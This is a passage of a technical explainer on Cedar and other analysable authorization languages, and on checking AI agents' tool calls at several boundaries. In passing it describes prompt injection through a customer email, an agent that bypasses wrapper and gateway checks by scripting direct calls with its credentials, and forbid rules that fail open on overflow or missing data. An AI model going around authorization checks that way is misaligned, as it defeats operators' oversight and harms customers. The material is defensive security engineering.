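# Analysable authorization languages such as Cedar, and enforcing one policy at every boundary an AI agent crosses

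## Authorization for AI agents and the places where it can be checked

An authorization policy is a set of rules for which actions are allowed, such as who may open a patient's file, which program may write to a database, or how large a refund a clerk may approve without a manager. Programmers have often buried these rules in the code of each application. With a policy language, they can keep the rules in a separate text that people can read and change. A few of these languages also limit what an author can write, so that a computer can prove what a policy allows before anyone uses it. Cedar is one of these few. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), developed it and released it as open source.

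Since about 2023, the programs that make requests have included AI agents, which choose their requests as they run. This raises the questions of where to check an agent's actions against a policy and how far anyone can show that the checks enforce what the policy's owners meant.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses each next step. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called a harness or an orchestrator, acts on that text. A tool is a function or service such as a web search, a file reader or a command line. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, for example the search text and the maximum number of results. The harness runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

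Many tools run on servers outside the agent's program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for an agent to list the tools on such a server and call them. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) cite counts of roughly 50 public MCP servers at the launch in November 2024 and more than 10,000 in December 2025. They also cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote servers, about 40 per cent of which exposed tools without authenticating callers. An operator therefore cannot rely on the remote server to check whether a call is authorized.

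The operator cannot rely on the model either. Instructions and data reach it in the same stream of text, and it does not dependably tell them apart. A customer's email to a support agent may contain a line such as "also refund order 7714", and the model may act on it. This is called prompt injection, and Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, draws the usual conclusion that nobody can trust the model's choice of tool, arguments and target on its own. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same argument and adds that a model can also invent a harmful action with no attacker present. AWS sells a product that does the checking, but the argument does not depend on that product. Since an email can steer the model, the model cannot enforce its own limits, and the check has to sit outside it.

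Wei and Xiong describe prompt injection as an attack on the integrity of the inputs to the authorization check. This description fits the inputs that the model supplies better than the others. In AWS's refund and discount examples, the customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, while the amount or quantity comes from the model's tool call. A rule that caps refunds at 500 dollars therefore holds whatever the model writes, but it still lets a misled model refund 300 dollars to the wrong person.

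### Deciding and enforcing

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization is the decision to permit or deny that party access to something. This definition of authorization comes from NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, the US standards institute's handbook on access rules that use attributes of people and things. The guide also separates two jobs that older systems often combined. A decision point evaluates the policy and returns allow or deny. An enforcement point intercepts the action, requests a decision from the decision point, and lets the action through or stops it.

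The question that passes between them is the request. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, a final standard of January 2026, give it four parts: a subject (who is asking), an action, a resource and an optional context. In that format, a support agent's wish to refund 300 dollars could look like this:

```
{ "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support-assistant" },
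  "action":   { "name": "process_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "7713" },
  "context":  { "refund_amount": 300 } }
```

The answer can be as short as `{ "decision": true }`. If the decision is `false`, the enforcement point must block the action. The standard doesn't specify a policy language, so an enforcement point can send the same request to a Cedar engine or another engine. It also doesn't specify where the enforcement point gets the number 300, though the source matters a great deal.

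The decision point sometimes returns no usable answer, because it is down or the request is malformed. The enforcement point can then refuse the action, which is called failing closed, or allow it, which is called failing open. Operators choose to fail open more often than an outsider might expect, because failing closed means that every outage of the decision point also halts the business.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

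The requirements for such a mechanism date back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who writes a hostile program. To counter it, the report proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

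Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, to show what they rule out. Most of the system ran in a state that suspended the hardware's memory checks, so the checks did not always run. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Several penetration exercises had also succeeded against it.

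Complete mediation, a design principle from 1975, requires a check for authority on every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. A system that caches approvals to save time must update them when permissions change. Agents quickly run into the problem of outdated approvals. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queues a message under an approval that someone withdraws before the message is sent.

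Wei and Xiong argue that sixty years of access control assumed trusted code would fix the set of possible requests, and that agents break this assumption. That goes too far as a reading of Anderson, whose 1972 design assumes a user who runs arbitrary hostile programs. A monitor built for that user works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the program. The harder problem now is deciding what authority to grant, because the decision is made before the agent has picked a plan. An agent asked to prepare a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service, and only the second plan discloses them to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang add that each boundary in such a task needs its own decision, since permission to read a document does not include permission to send it on.

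### One refund at four boundaries

For example, a rule may let support agents issue refunds under 500 dollars. As a 300-dollar refund moves outward from the model, it crosses a boundary at each place where the action passes from one component to another and someone could check it.

The call begins in the agent's own process. Shaw notes that a wrapper around the refund function receives every argument and the tool's definition, but no network destination. Coding agents often provide a similar hook that runs before each tool call. Either can apply the 500-dollar rule directly. However, a wrapper shares a process with the code it must restrain, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that nobody can tamper with the mechanism.

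If the refund tool lives on an MCP server, the call leaves the process as an MCP message. A gateway, which is an enforcement point between an agent and its tool servers, reads the tool's name and arguments from the message, so it too can compare 300 with 500. It may have less information about the caller. In the system that Shaw studied, for example, the gateway takes the client's identity from its own configuration.

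Suppose the tool server then turns the call into a web request to a payment company, and the operator routes such traffic through a proxy, which suits operators who do not control the agent's code. The proxy in Shaw's system reads the destination and the top-level fields of the request's body, but it has no description of the tool to help interpret them. If the payment company counts in cents, a refund of 300 appears as 30000, and a proxy that compares this with the limit of 500 wrongly refuses it. If the amount is one level further down in the body, the proxy cannot read it. Someone has to translate what each boundary receives into a common description, a step called normalization, before a single policy can apply to it.

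The operating system is the lowest level at which an agent's actions can be checked. According to *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring which of an agent's actions a control checks, the kernel can supply file paths, network endpoints and the history of processes, but not the identity of the tool or the session. At this level, the refund is a process that opens a connection to the payment company's address, and a refund of 3,000 dollars looks the same.

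| Boundary | What a check there can read | Can it apply "under 500 dollars"? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | Arguments and tool definition | Yes |
| MCP gateway | Tool name and arguments of calls routed through it | Yes |
| Network proxy | Destination and, where readable, fields of the body | Only after translation |
| Operating system | Files, connections, processes | No; it can block the payment company altogether |

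A check in the wrapper or the gateway, the places this table favours, does not cover every way the agent can act. If the agent can get hold of the credentials, it can write a short script that sends the refund straight to the payment company, and neither the wrapper nor the gateway receives a tool call. The connection is still visible to the operating system. Toyoda and colleagues state the general rule that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same gap for an agent with permission to grant read access to one code repository. The operator guards the graphical dialog, but a command-line instruction reaches the same stored data through a handler that nobody registered.

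Checking at several boundaries narrows the gap, but the boundaries may produce different results. Shaw distinguishes three kinds of error. The code at one boundary may translate the action into a different question, as with the cents. It may mishandle the answer, for example by forwarding a refund that the decision point denied. Or the decision logic may be wrong, in which case every boundary repeats the mistake. Comparing the boundaries can expose the first two kinds of error, but not one that they all share.

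### What a solver does, and what "sound" and "complete" mean

Proofs about policies mostly rest on an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula can contain numbers, strings, sets and the like. To prove a claim about a policy, one asks the solver for a violation. Let *a* be the amount of a refund. The rule allows the refund when *a* < 500, and the claim is that no refund of 500 dollars or more gets through. A violation would have to satisfy

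*a* < 500 and *a* ≥ 500.

No number satisfies the formula, so the solver reports that it has no solution, and the claim holds for every amount, including those that no tester would have tried. If the author mistypes the limit as 5000, the formula becomes *a* < 5000 and *a* ≥ 500, which *a* = 500 satisfies. The solver returns such a value as a counterexample, a concrete request for which the claim fails. AWS gives two examples of similar mistakes. A rule that requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" never allows anything, and a rule that accepts order quantities of at least 100 or under 100 accepts every quantity.

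An analysis is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property does hold for every request the analysis covers. It is complete if every violation it reports can really occur. An analysis can be one without being the other. A tool that tested every whole-dollar amount up to 1,000 and then reported the policy safe would miss a stray clause that allows refunds of exactly 7,000 dollars. It would be unsound, although every violation it found would be real. A tool that treated the two *a*'s in the formula as separate numbers could satisfy the first half with 300 and the second with 600, and so report a violation in a correct policy. It would be incomplete, but it would never report an unsafe policy as safe. Unsoundness is the worse fault for security, but incompleteness also matters because people stop reading alarms that are usually false. An analysis can be both sound and complete,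 with a solver that always reaches an answer, only if the policy language leaves out a good deal, and Cedar's designers accepted that restriction.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Anderson already asked anyone who wanted a system certified to prove that the system's model is secure and to demonstrate that the system as built corresponds to the model. Policies for agents involve four claims to establish, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

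1. The policy means what its analysis reports. A solver works on a formula, and some program has to translate the policy into that formula. If the translation treats a missing amount as zero while the language treats it as an error, the proof is about a different policy.
2. The engine computes the policy. The engine is the code that evaluates real requests at the decision point. An engine that compared amounts as text would put "1000" before "500" and allow the larger refund, however carefully someone had analysed the rule.
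3. Every action reaches a check and gets the same answer wherever that check sits. The script that goes straight to the payment company defeats the first half of this claim, and the proxy that reads cents as dollars defeats the second.
4. The policy matches intent, that is, what the people responsible for it meant to allow and forbid. Perhaps the manager who asked for the limit meant 500 dollars per customer per month. The rule caps each refund separately, so an agent can refund the same customer 300 dollars on Monday and 300 more on Tuesday, with a correct proof, a correct engine and a check at every boundary.

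## How Cedar is limited so that its policies can be analysed

Suppose the company in the refund example adds a second requirement, that nobody refunds an order older than 90 days. In Cedar, its policy then consists of two rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.refund_amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
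when { resource.age_days > 90 };
```

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the designers' main account of the language, divides such a rule into an effect, a scope and optional conditions. The effect is `permit` or `forbid`. The scope, in parentheses, limits the rule to certain principals (Cedar's word for whoever makes the request), actions and resources. The conditions follow `when` or `unless`. Cedar's own texts call each rule a policy, but the word is more useful for the whole set of rules.

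### Deciding three requests by hand

To decide a request, the engine evaluates each rule and then combines the results.

| Refund | Age of order | `permit` rule | `forbid` rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 dollars | 30 days | true | false | Allow |
| 300 dollars | 120 days | true | true | Deny |
| 600 dollars | 30 days | false | false | Deny |

The engine denies the refund on the 120-day-old order because the `forbid` rule applies. No rule forbids the 600-dollar refund, but the engine denies it because no rule permits it. The policy also denies a refund of exactly 500 dollars, but it allows a smaller one on an order exactly 90 days old.

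In general, let *S* be the set of rules that evaluate to true for a request. The decision is

Allow, if *S* contains at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule; otherwise Deny.

A request that no rule covers is therefore denied (default deny), and a single true `forbid` rule overrides all true `permit` rules. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because *S* is a set and evaluating one rule cannot change the result of another. A new `permit` rule can only add to what the policy allows, and a new `forbid` rule can only take away from it. Reviewers can therefore understand the 90-day rule without reading any `permit` rule, including those written later, a benefit that Cedar's guide to authorization points out.

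### The entity store and the hierarchy

The amount arrives with the request, but the age of the order comes from the entity store, the data about users and resources that the application gives the engine. Each entity has a type and an identifier, as in `Order::"7713"`, and can also have attributes and parents. For example, `Agent::"support-assistant"` may belong to `Team::"refunds"`, which in turn belongs to `Team::"support"`. The condition `principal in Team::"support"` is then true for this agent, although nobody added it to that team directly. No entity may be its own ancestor. The store keeps the full set of ancestors for each entity, so an `in` test takes a single lookup (Torlak, 2024, in the talk *Cedar*).

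Attributes and a hierarchy let a rule grant access by role (membership of a team), by attribute (the age of an order) or by relation. For example, the relation `principal in resource.readers` is true if the principal belongs to the group in the resource's `readers` attribute.

The engine has no clock and no database connection, so the application originally had to work out that order 7713 was 120 days old and supply that number. A later extension added dates and durations, so a rule can now do the subtraction, but the application still supplies the current time. An application with a lot of data may send only the entities it considers relevant. Cedar's guide to level validation describes an optional check that helps with this choice by limiting how much entity data a request can need.

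### The schema and the validator

A schema declares which types of entities exist, which attributes they have and which actions apply to them. A schema for the refund policy could look like this:

```
entity Team in [Team];
entity Agent in [Team];
entity Order { age_days: Long };
action process_refund appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Order],
  context: { refund_amount: Long }
};
```

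`Long` means a 64-bit whole number. The validator, a type checker, checks the policy against the schema before anyone uses the policy. It rejects a rule that misspells `refund_amount`, compares the amount with the text `"500"`, or reads an optional attribute without first using `has` to check that it is present. It also warns about conditions that can never be true. Without the validator, people would first notice such a mistake when a rule had no effect.

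The validator checks each rule separately for every combination of action, principal type and resource type that the schema allows. A naive version of this check would produce many false alarms. Suppose the schema also had an action `answer_ticket` on tickets, which have no `age_days`. For that action, the 90-day rule begins by comparing `answer_ticket` with `process_refund`. The validator gives this comparison a special type, *False*, whose only value is false. Evaluation must stop there, so the validator ignores the rest of the rule and does not report an error for the missing attribute.

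Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs, to prove a theorem about Cedar's validator. If a rule passes validation, and the request and entity store conform to the schema, evaluating the rule cannot fail because of a type mismatch or an undeclared attribute. Work on the proof exposed several bugs in the design.

Cedar's guide to validation lists the errors that the theorem does not exclude:

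- A sum can be too large for 64 bits, in which case Cedar raises an error.
- A rule can read an attribute of an entity that is missing from the store.
- A text that should contain an IP address or a decimal number can be malformed. The validator's default strict mode prevents this.

The theorem also does not cover data that does not match the schema, such as an age that arrives as the text `"120"`. Cedar has tools that check requests and entities against the schema, but the engine does not run them by default.

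### When a `forbid` rule fails

The remaining errors matter because when a rule raises one, "it is ignored", according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), a paper on the engine's development. Suppose an agent asks to refund 300 dollars on order 7713, which is 120 days old, but the application has not put the order in the entity store. The `permit` rule needs only the amount and evaluates to true. The `forbid` rule raises an error because it tries to read `resource.age_days` from the missing order. The engine skips the `forbid` rule, so *S* contains only the `permit` rule and the decision is Allow.

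An error in a `permit` rule can only lead to a denial (the rule fails closed), but an error in a `forbid` rule can let a forbidden action through (the rule fails open).

The designers considered denying every request for which some rule fails. Their guide gives the reason they decided against it, which is that an application running well with 100 rules might suddenly refuse everything because of an error in the 101st. That is a reasonable worry for a photo-sharing site. For an agent that pays out money, many operators would prefer the outage, and they can have it. The engine's response lists the rules that failed, so the enforcement point can refuse an action whenever the list isn't empty. The cloud-computing blog One Cloud Please suggests this, and also shows how to write a `forbid` rule that blocks when data is missing. Applied to refunds, the pattern is:

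```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
unless { resource has age_days && resource.age_days <= 90 };
```

The `has` test is false if the attribute or the whole entity is missing. The exception then does not apply, and the engine denies the refund. It is easy to put the guard in the wrong place. With `when { resource has age_days && resource.age_days > 90 }`, a missing age makes the condition false, so the error disappears from the diagnostics but the refund still goes through. Neither version helps if the age arrives as text, because the comparison then fails.

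Arithmetic in a policy needs care when the numbers come from a model's tool call, because they can be large enough to overflow. Suppose one rule permits all refunds and another forbids those for which `context.refund_amount + context.shipping > 500`. If a misled model enters a refund amount of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest 64-bit whole number, adding one dollar of shipping causes an overflow. The `forbid` rule then fails with an error, and the engine allows the refund, although a payment company would presumably reject such a sum. Cedar's validator does not check for overflow, but a solver can find it because Cedar's translation of policies into formulas represents such errors explicitly.

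### What each restriction buys

In a talk, Torlak describes conditions as "pure, loop-free expressions". Cedar can test whether a set contains a value, but it cannot apply a test to each item in an order. Evaluation therefore always ends, usually in time proportional to the size of the input, though Cutler and colleagues put the worst case at quadratic time and Torlak at cubic. This restriction helps the solver even more, because each condition becomes one formula of fixed size. A loop over an unknown number of items would generally require a quantifier, the "for all" or "there exists" of logic. The restriction also makes some policies less convenient to write. If the company wants to refuse refunds on orders in which any item costs more than 200 dollars, the application has to find the most expensive item and supply its price.

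Rules also have no side effects. According to Cedar's security guide, they cannot read files or use the network, and evaluating one rule cannot affect another. The decision therefore depends only on the policy, the request and the entity store, so the solver only has to treat the request and the store as unknowns. If a rule could look up an exchange rate on a website, a proof would have to account for whatever the website might return.

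Cedar's engine stores nothing between requests, so a solver can analyse one request at a time without covering every possible history. A policy can take into account what a customer has already received this month only if the application keeps the total and passes it in.

Types determine what kind of value each of the solver's unknowns can hold. Under the schema, `resource.age_days` is a 64-bit number in every request, whereas without a schema it could be a number, text or missing. The designers also left out subtyping among entity types to keep the translation manageable, so an author cannot declare `RushOrder` as a kind of `Order` and have the rules for orders cover it automatically.

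Cedar has few operations on text. A rule can test whether two strings are equal or match a string against a pattern in which `*` stands for any characters, as in `like "refund-*"`. Cedar has no regular expressions, the more powerful pattern language that programmers use to describe text such as exactly four digits. The designers left them out for safety, partly because a badly written expression can take very long to evaluate. The test suite in Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* allowed a twentieth of a second for a policy with a regular expression. Three engines failed, including Teleport's own, and the test did not apply to Cedar.

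### How the restrictions keep every policy decidable

A class of formulas is decidable if some procedure always finishes and correctly reports whether a formula in the class can be true. Let *a* be the amount of a refund and *d* the age of the order. With the data in place, the policy allows a refund exactly when

*a* < 500 and not (*d* > 90).

Both unknowns are 64-bit numbers, so a computer could in principle try every combination, though a solver has much faster methods. Other policies involve strings, sets and records. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a later paper on Cedar's analysis tools, lists the logical theories that cover them: uninterpreted functions and parts of the theories of fixed-width numbers, strings, finite sets and structured data. An uninterpreted function is constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. The translation uses such functions to represent an unknown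 entity store, in which each order has an age that the formula doesn't specify.

The entity hierarchy was harder to encode. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. No real hierarchy satisfies it, because no entity may be its own ancestor. A solver that can assign ancestors freely would satisfy it anyway and report a violation that cannot occur, which would make the analysis incomplete. Adding the laws that no team is its own ancestor and that the ancestors of a team's ancestors are also its own would rule this out, but these laws need "for all" quantifiers, which make the encoding undecidable. In practice, solvers then run out of time or return "unknown".

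The solution depends on the ban on loops. A loop-free condition can refer to only a finite number of entities, and the translator can list them by reading the text. For `principal in Team::"support"`, the list is the principal and that one team. The translator then needs to impose the laws only on the listed entities, using an ordinary constraint for each entity or pair that needs one. If a rule could climb the hierarchy for an unknown number of steps, the translator could not make this list.

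Every Cedar analysis assumes that the store contains all the entities that the policy, the request and the stored data refer to. Torlak explains that without this assumption, missing data could violate nearly every interesting property. A proof that nobody gets a refund on an order older than 90 days therefore does not apply if the application fails to supply order 7713.

### Rego, XACML, AWS IAM and Progent

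Other policy languages make different trade-offs. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source decision point. XACML is an older standard for writing policies in XML. AWS customers use the IAM language to control access to their cloud resources. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language designed for AI agents that applies rules directly to tool calls.

| Language | What its rules can use | What tools can prove |
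|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Request, entity attributes and hierarchy, simple text patterns | Sound and complete answers about any validated policy |
| Rego | Searches through nested data, author-defined rules, many built-in functions | No general guarantee |
| XACML | Attributes, with more general searches and text matching than Cedar | Properties of policies in subsets of the language |
| AWS IAM | Attributes of requests to AWS, without an entity store or nested expressions | Sound answers, but not complete ones |
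| Progent | Tool name and arguments, regular expressions | Whether a changed policy allows any new tool call |

Rego descends from Datalog, a logic language for querying data. Policy writers can define their own notions of evidence, priority and hierarchy in Rego. They also have to define what "allow" and "deny" mean, because neither is built into the language. Anyone who later reads the policy has to work out which definitions they chose. Cutler and colleagues argue that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build, because no procedure can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. A tool might still handle most Rego policies in practice, but it could not guarantee an answer for every one.

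Cutler and colleagues also found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. Part of the gap arose because their Rego policies recomputed group membership for each request. They acknowledge that computing memberships in advance makes Rego scale much better.

Researchers have built several analysers for XACML. Cutler and colleagues describe one of them, Margrave, as sound for a limited subset of the language. They describe another, which translates policies into logical formulas without numbers, as neither sound nor complete. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) also finds gaps in the existing approaches, including those that use SMT solvers, though the comparison is part of its case for its own method.

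A simple language does not automatically permit a complete analysis. The IAM language is much simpler than Cedar, yet Zelkova, the analyser AWS runs for it about a billion times a day, can report violations that cannot occur. Torlak names encoding constraints on text as one of Zelkova's main challenges, which suggests that the choice of features to leave out of a language matters more than its size.

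Progent's rules resemble Cedar's in that a call that matches no rule is blocked and `forbid` rules come first. The 500-dollar limit is easy to write as a condition on the refund tool's amount. The 90-day limit is harder because Progent has no entity store, and its conditions can refer only to the arguments of the tool call. The tool would need to take the order's age as an argument, and the model could then bypass the limit by supplying a false age.

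Progent instead uses its solver to check any policy changes that a language model proposes while an agent works. If the new policy allows any call that the old one did not, the change needs approval, which an operator can leave to a person or automate. Shi and colleagues state that comparing the two policies is decidable even though their rules may contain regular expressions. If so, Cedar's ban on regular expressions is useful partly because it makes evaluation time predictable.

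Independent comparisons of these languages are scarce. In 2024, AWS hired the security firm Trail of Bits to assess threats to Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and resources. Teleport, which sells access-control software, then paid another security firm, Doyensec, to turn that kind of assessment into tests that run on the engines. One test requires `deny` rules to hold even when a runtime error occurs. OpenFGA and Teleport's engine passed and Rego failed. The published results also list Cedar as failing, but as a prediction. A real run did show that Cedar's validation misses overflows and absent entities, which Cedar's own guide also documents. Many of the suite's other results are predictions too, and its developers discourage using it to rank engines.

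### The case for a richer language

The main argument for a richer language is that the application often has to compute what Cedar leaves out, such as the age of the order or its most expensive item. Proofs about the policy don't cover the application's code, and a reviewer who reads only the policy will not see it. Cutler and colleagues make the same complaint about Rego when they note that computing group memberships in advance moves part of the authorization logic into the application. The complaint applies to Cedar whenever a rule needs a loop. A Rego policy could examine the items itself, and a reviewer could read the whole decision in one place.

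The designers' own examples show a smaller loss. They rebuilt two sample applications from OpenFGA in Cedar, one of them modelled on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenFGA's version lets a repository have several owners, who can be people or organizations, while the Cedar version allows only one organization. Rego can also return structured data instead of a yes or no, which is useful if a policy should decide, for instance, which fields of a customer record an agent may see. *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar*, by Styra, the company that created Rego, also objects on practical grounds that Cedar's only official library is for the programming language Rust.

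Cedar's limits have changed over time. When the developers added dates and durations, they specified 15 new functions and extended the proofs to cover them. Torlak reports that this took 26 working days for the core language and 8 more for the analysis tools. A language without proofs could have added the same functions with far less work, but each addition would have made it harder to build an analyser later.

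A language can also be restricted in other places. *Tether* (2026) presents an agent policy language whose rules, unlike Cedar's, can depend on what the agent did earlier. Its verifier can still prove chosen properties for action sequences of any length, for example that secret data never reaches the agent's context. The paper's benchmark policy has 24 rules, plus many lists of allowed items and exempt file paths, and *Tether* argues that stating the property to prove can be simpler than writing the policy correctly.

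## Proofs about what a policy allows

For a policy of two rules, a person can write out the solver's formula and solve it on paper.

### Two rules that cancel each other

AWS describes a shop in which one rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. Let *t* be the customer's tier and *a* the amount. Cedar allows a request if some `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does, so these two rules allow a refund exactly when

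*t* = "Gold" and *a* < 100 and not ((*t* = "Gold" or *t* = "Platinum") and *a* < 500).

The formula first requires a gold customer. For a gold customer, the tier test inside the "not" is true, so the "not" reduces to *a* ≥ 500. An allowed refund would have to be both under 100 dollars and at least 500 dollars, which is impossible. Gold customers therefore get no refunds, and neither does anyone else, because the only `permit` rule is for gold customers.

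Every request that matches the `permit` rule also matches the `forbid` rule, and an analyser can search for this pattern in any policy. The proof doesn't show which rule is wrong. Someone may have typed `<` instead of `>` in the `forbid` rule, or the company may have stopped small refunds on purpose and forgotten to delete the older `permit` rule.

A single test with a 50-dollar refund would also have exposed this conflict. Mistakes in policy edits can be harder to catch, because the tests written for the old policy may all still pass.

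### An edit that looks stricter than it is

In another of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order contains a limited-edition product. Someone then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the order also has more than 200 units. A reader may think the extra condition makes the rule stricter.

Let *q* be the number of units, and let *L* mean that the order contains a limited-edition product. The old rule allows the discount when *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*. The new rule allows it when *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200). To find out whether the edit loosened anything, one asks for an order that the new rule allows and the old rule doesn't:

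*q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200) and not (*q* ≥ 50 and not *L*).

Since *q* is at least 50, the last part requires *L*. With *L* true, the middle part requires *q* ≤ 200. The edit therefore extended the discount to every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 units, and AWS's counterexample is an order of 73 units. A tester who tried limited-edition orders of 20 and 250 units would have seen no difference between the versions.

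The same question in the other direction asks for an order that the old rule allows and the new one doesn't. It would have to satisfy both *L* and not *L*, so there is none. Together the two answers classify any edit, with the labels that AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* uses for its comparison tool:

| Does the new policy allow something the old one denies? | Does the old policy allow something the new one denies? | Result |
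|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

A change can also tighten a policy by accident. In AWS's example of a photo-sharing site, a single rule lets people see their own photos and anyone's image files that are not private. A developer splits it into three shorter rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The new `forbid` rule also blocks owners from seeing their own private photos, so the comparison reports "Less permissive". After the developer replaces the `forbid` rule with an exception inside the rule about image files, the tool reports "Equivalent".

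### Translating any policy

SymCert, the framework Torlak built in Lean, does this translation for any policy that passes Cedar's validator, and it includes proofs that the translation is correct. Like the validator, it handles each combination of principal type, action and resource type separately, so the type of every value is known in advance.

The request and the entity store are the unknowns. The encoding that Cutler and colleagues describe represents an entity as a labelled identifier and the store as a set of functions. For example, one function gives the attributes of each order, and another gives the ancestors of each team.

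A component called the symbolic compiler then works through each rule and replaces every operation with its counterpart in the solver's language. Errors need separate treatment, because a Cedar rule that raises an error does not apply. The compiler therefore gives each expression one of two kinds of result, "error" or "value". For the rule that forbids a refund when `context.refund_amount + context.shipping > 500`, with *a* for the refund and *s* for the shipping, the result is

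error, if *a* + *s* overflows; otherwise the value of *a* + *s* > 500.

The symbolic authorizer combines the rules into a formula that is true when at least one `permit` rule has the value true and no `forbid` rule does. If the sum overflows, the `forbid` rule has no value, so the formula shows the refund as allowed, as Cedar would decide.

The compiler also simplifies formulas as it builds them. Torlak reports that the simplifications and error handling led to subtle bugs during development, and that the proofs caught them. In a hypothetical example, the compiler might replace "*x* and false" with "false". If computing *x* overflows, however, Cedar raises an error before it reaches the "false". The compiler would therefore simplify the condition "not (*x* and false)" to true, and the analysis would count a rule that the engine skips because of the error.

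### "Denies all", step by step

In Torlak's main example, the analysis checks whether a policy denies every request. The policy belongs to an imaginary learning platform, and its one rule lets any user take a course that is in the category "CS" and has level "100". The policy plainly allows something, but the analysis still has to find a request that shows this, along with an entity store in which the request would succeed.

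The unknowns that matter are the requested course *r*, the level of each course, and the ancestors of each course and category. The compiler and the authorizer reduce the question to whether this can be true:

CS ∈ ancestors(*r*) and level(*r*) = "100".

The formula so far leaves the solver free to invent impossible hierarchies. The hierarchy enforcer adds the laws that rule them out, but only for the finite set of entities the policy can reach, which keeps the problem decidable. Cedar's documentation lists the expressions that the enforcer collects for this purpose: request variables, entities named in a rule, and attributes or tags that hold an entity. An if-then-else can also yield an entity, but only by passing on one of these. Here the enforcer needs two constraints:

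- CS ∉ ancestors(CS), so the category is not its own ancestor.
- If CS ∈ ancestors(*r*), then ancestors(CS) ⊆ ancestors(*r*), so the course inherits the ancestors of its category.

SymCert passes all three formulas to the solver. If the solver reported that nothing satisfies them, the analysis would conclude that the policy denies everything. In this case the solver finds values that do satisfy them. Its answer must define each function for every possible course and category, which it does with a lookup table and a default value. In Torlak's example the defaults are enough:

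| Unknown | Solver's answer | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requested course | "Lean 101" | "Lean 101" |
| Level of a course | "100" for all courses | Unchanged |
| Ancestors of a course | CS and All for all courses | CS and All for "Lean 101", none for other courses |
| Ancestors of a category | All for all categories | All for CS, none for other categories |

The solver's answer makes the category "All" its own ancestor, which Cedar does not permit. This was possible because no constraint mentioned "All".

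The last component, the counterexample extractor, turns the solver's answer into data that Cedar accepts. It first repairs the hierarchy. Entities that the policy can reach keep the ancestors the solver gave them, and all others lose theirs, which removes the cycle at "All". An entity without ancestors cannot break either law, so the repair is always safe.

The repaired functions still cover infinitely many courses and categories, but an entity store is finite, so the extractor keeps only the entities that occur in the policy, the request or the lookup tables. It keeps "All", although the rule never mentions it, because otherwise the entry for "Lean 101" would refer to an entity missing from the store. The result is a request by the user Alice to take "Lean 101", and a small entity store in which the course belongs to CS and All.

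Anyone can check such a counterexample without trusting the analysis, by running it through the ordinary Cedar engine. The example in Cedar's guide to the Rust version (2025) does this and confirms that the engine makes the predicted decision.

### Why the translation is correct

The proof that the compiler is correct uses the following notation. Let *E* be a concrete environment, which consists of one request and one entity store. Let *X* be a symbolic environment, which has unknowns in place of some or all of the data. An interpretation *I* assigns each unknown a value, and *X*[*I*] is *X* with those values filled in. The sign ≈ means that both sides represent the same data or the same result. All environments are well-formed, which for *E* means that the store contains every entity referred to and that the hierarchy is legal.

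Compiler correctness is then the following statement about every well-typed expression *e*:

if *E* ≈ *X*[*I*], then eval(*e*, *E*) ≈ compile(*e*, *X*)[*I*].

Evaluating a condition on a real request gives the same result as translating the condition into a formula and then putting in the request's data. In this statement, eval is the definition of Cedar in Lean. The proof does not cover the production engine, which is written in Rust, so the developers use tests to check whether the engine agrees with that definition.

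Torlak first attempted a direct proof in Dafny, another language for verified programs. Every step had to deal with evaluation, translation and interpretation at once. The proof reached roughly 8,000 lines for part of Cedar and was fragile and hard to maintain. None of its intermediate results helped with the other components. SymCert instead divides the theorem into two properties.

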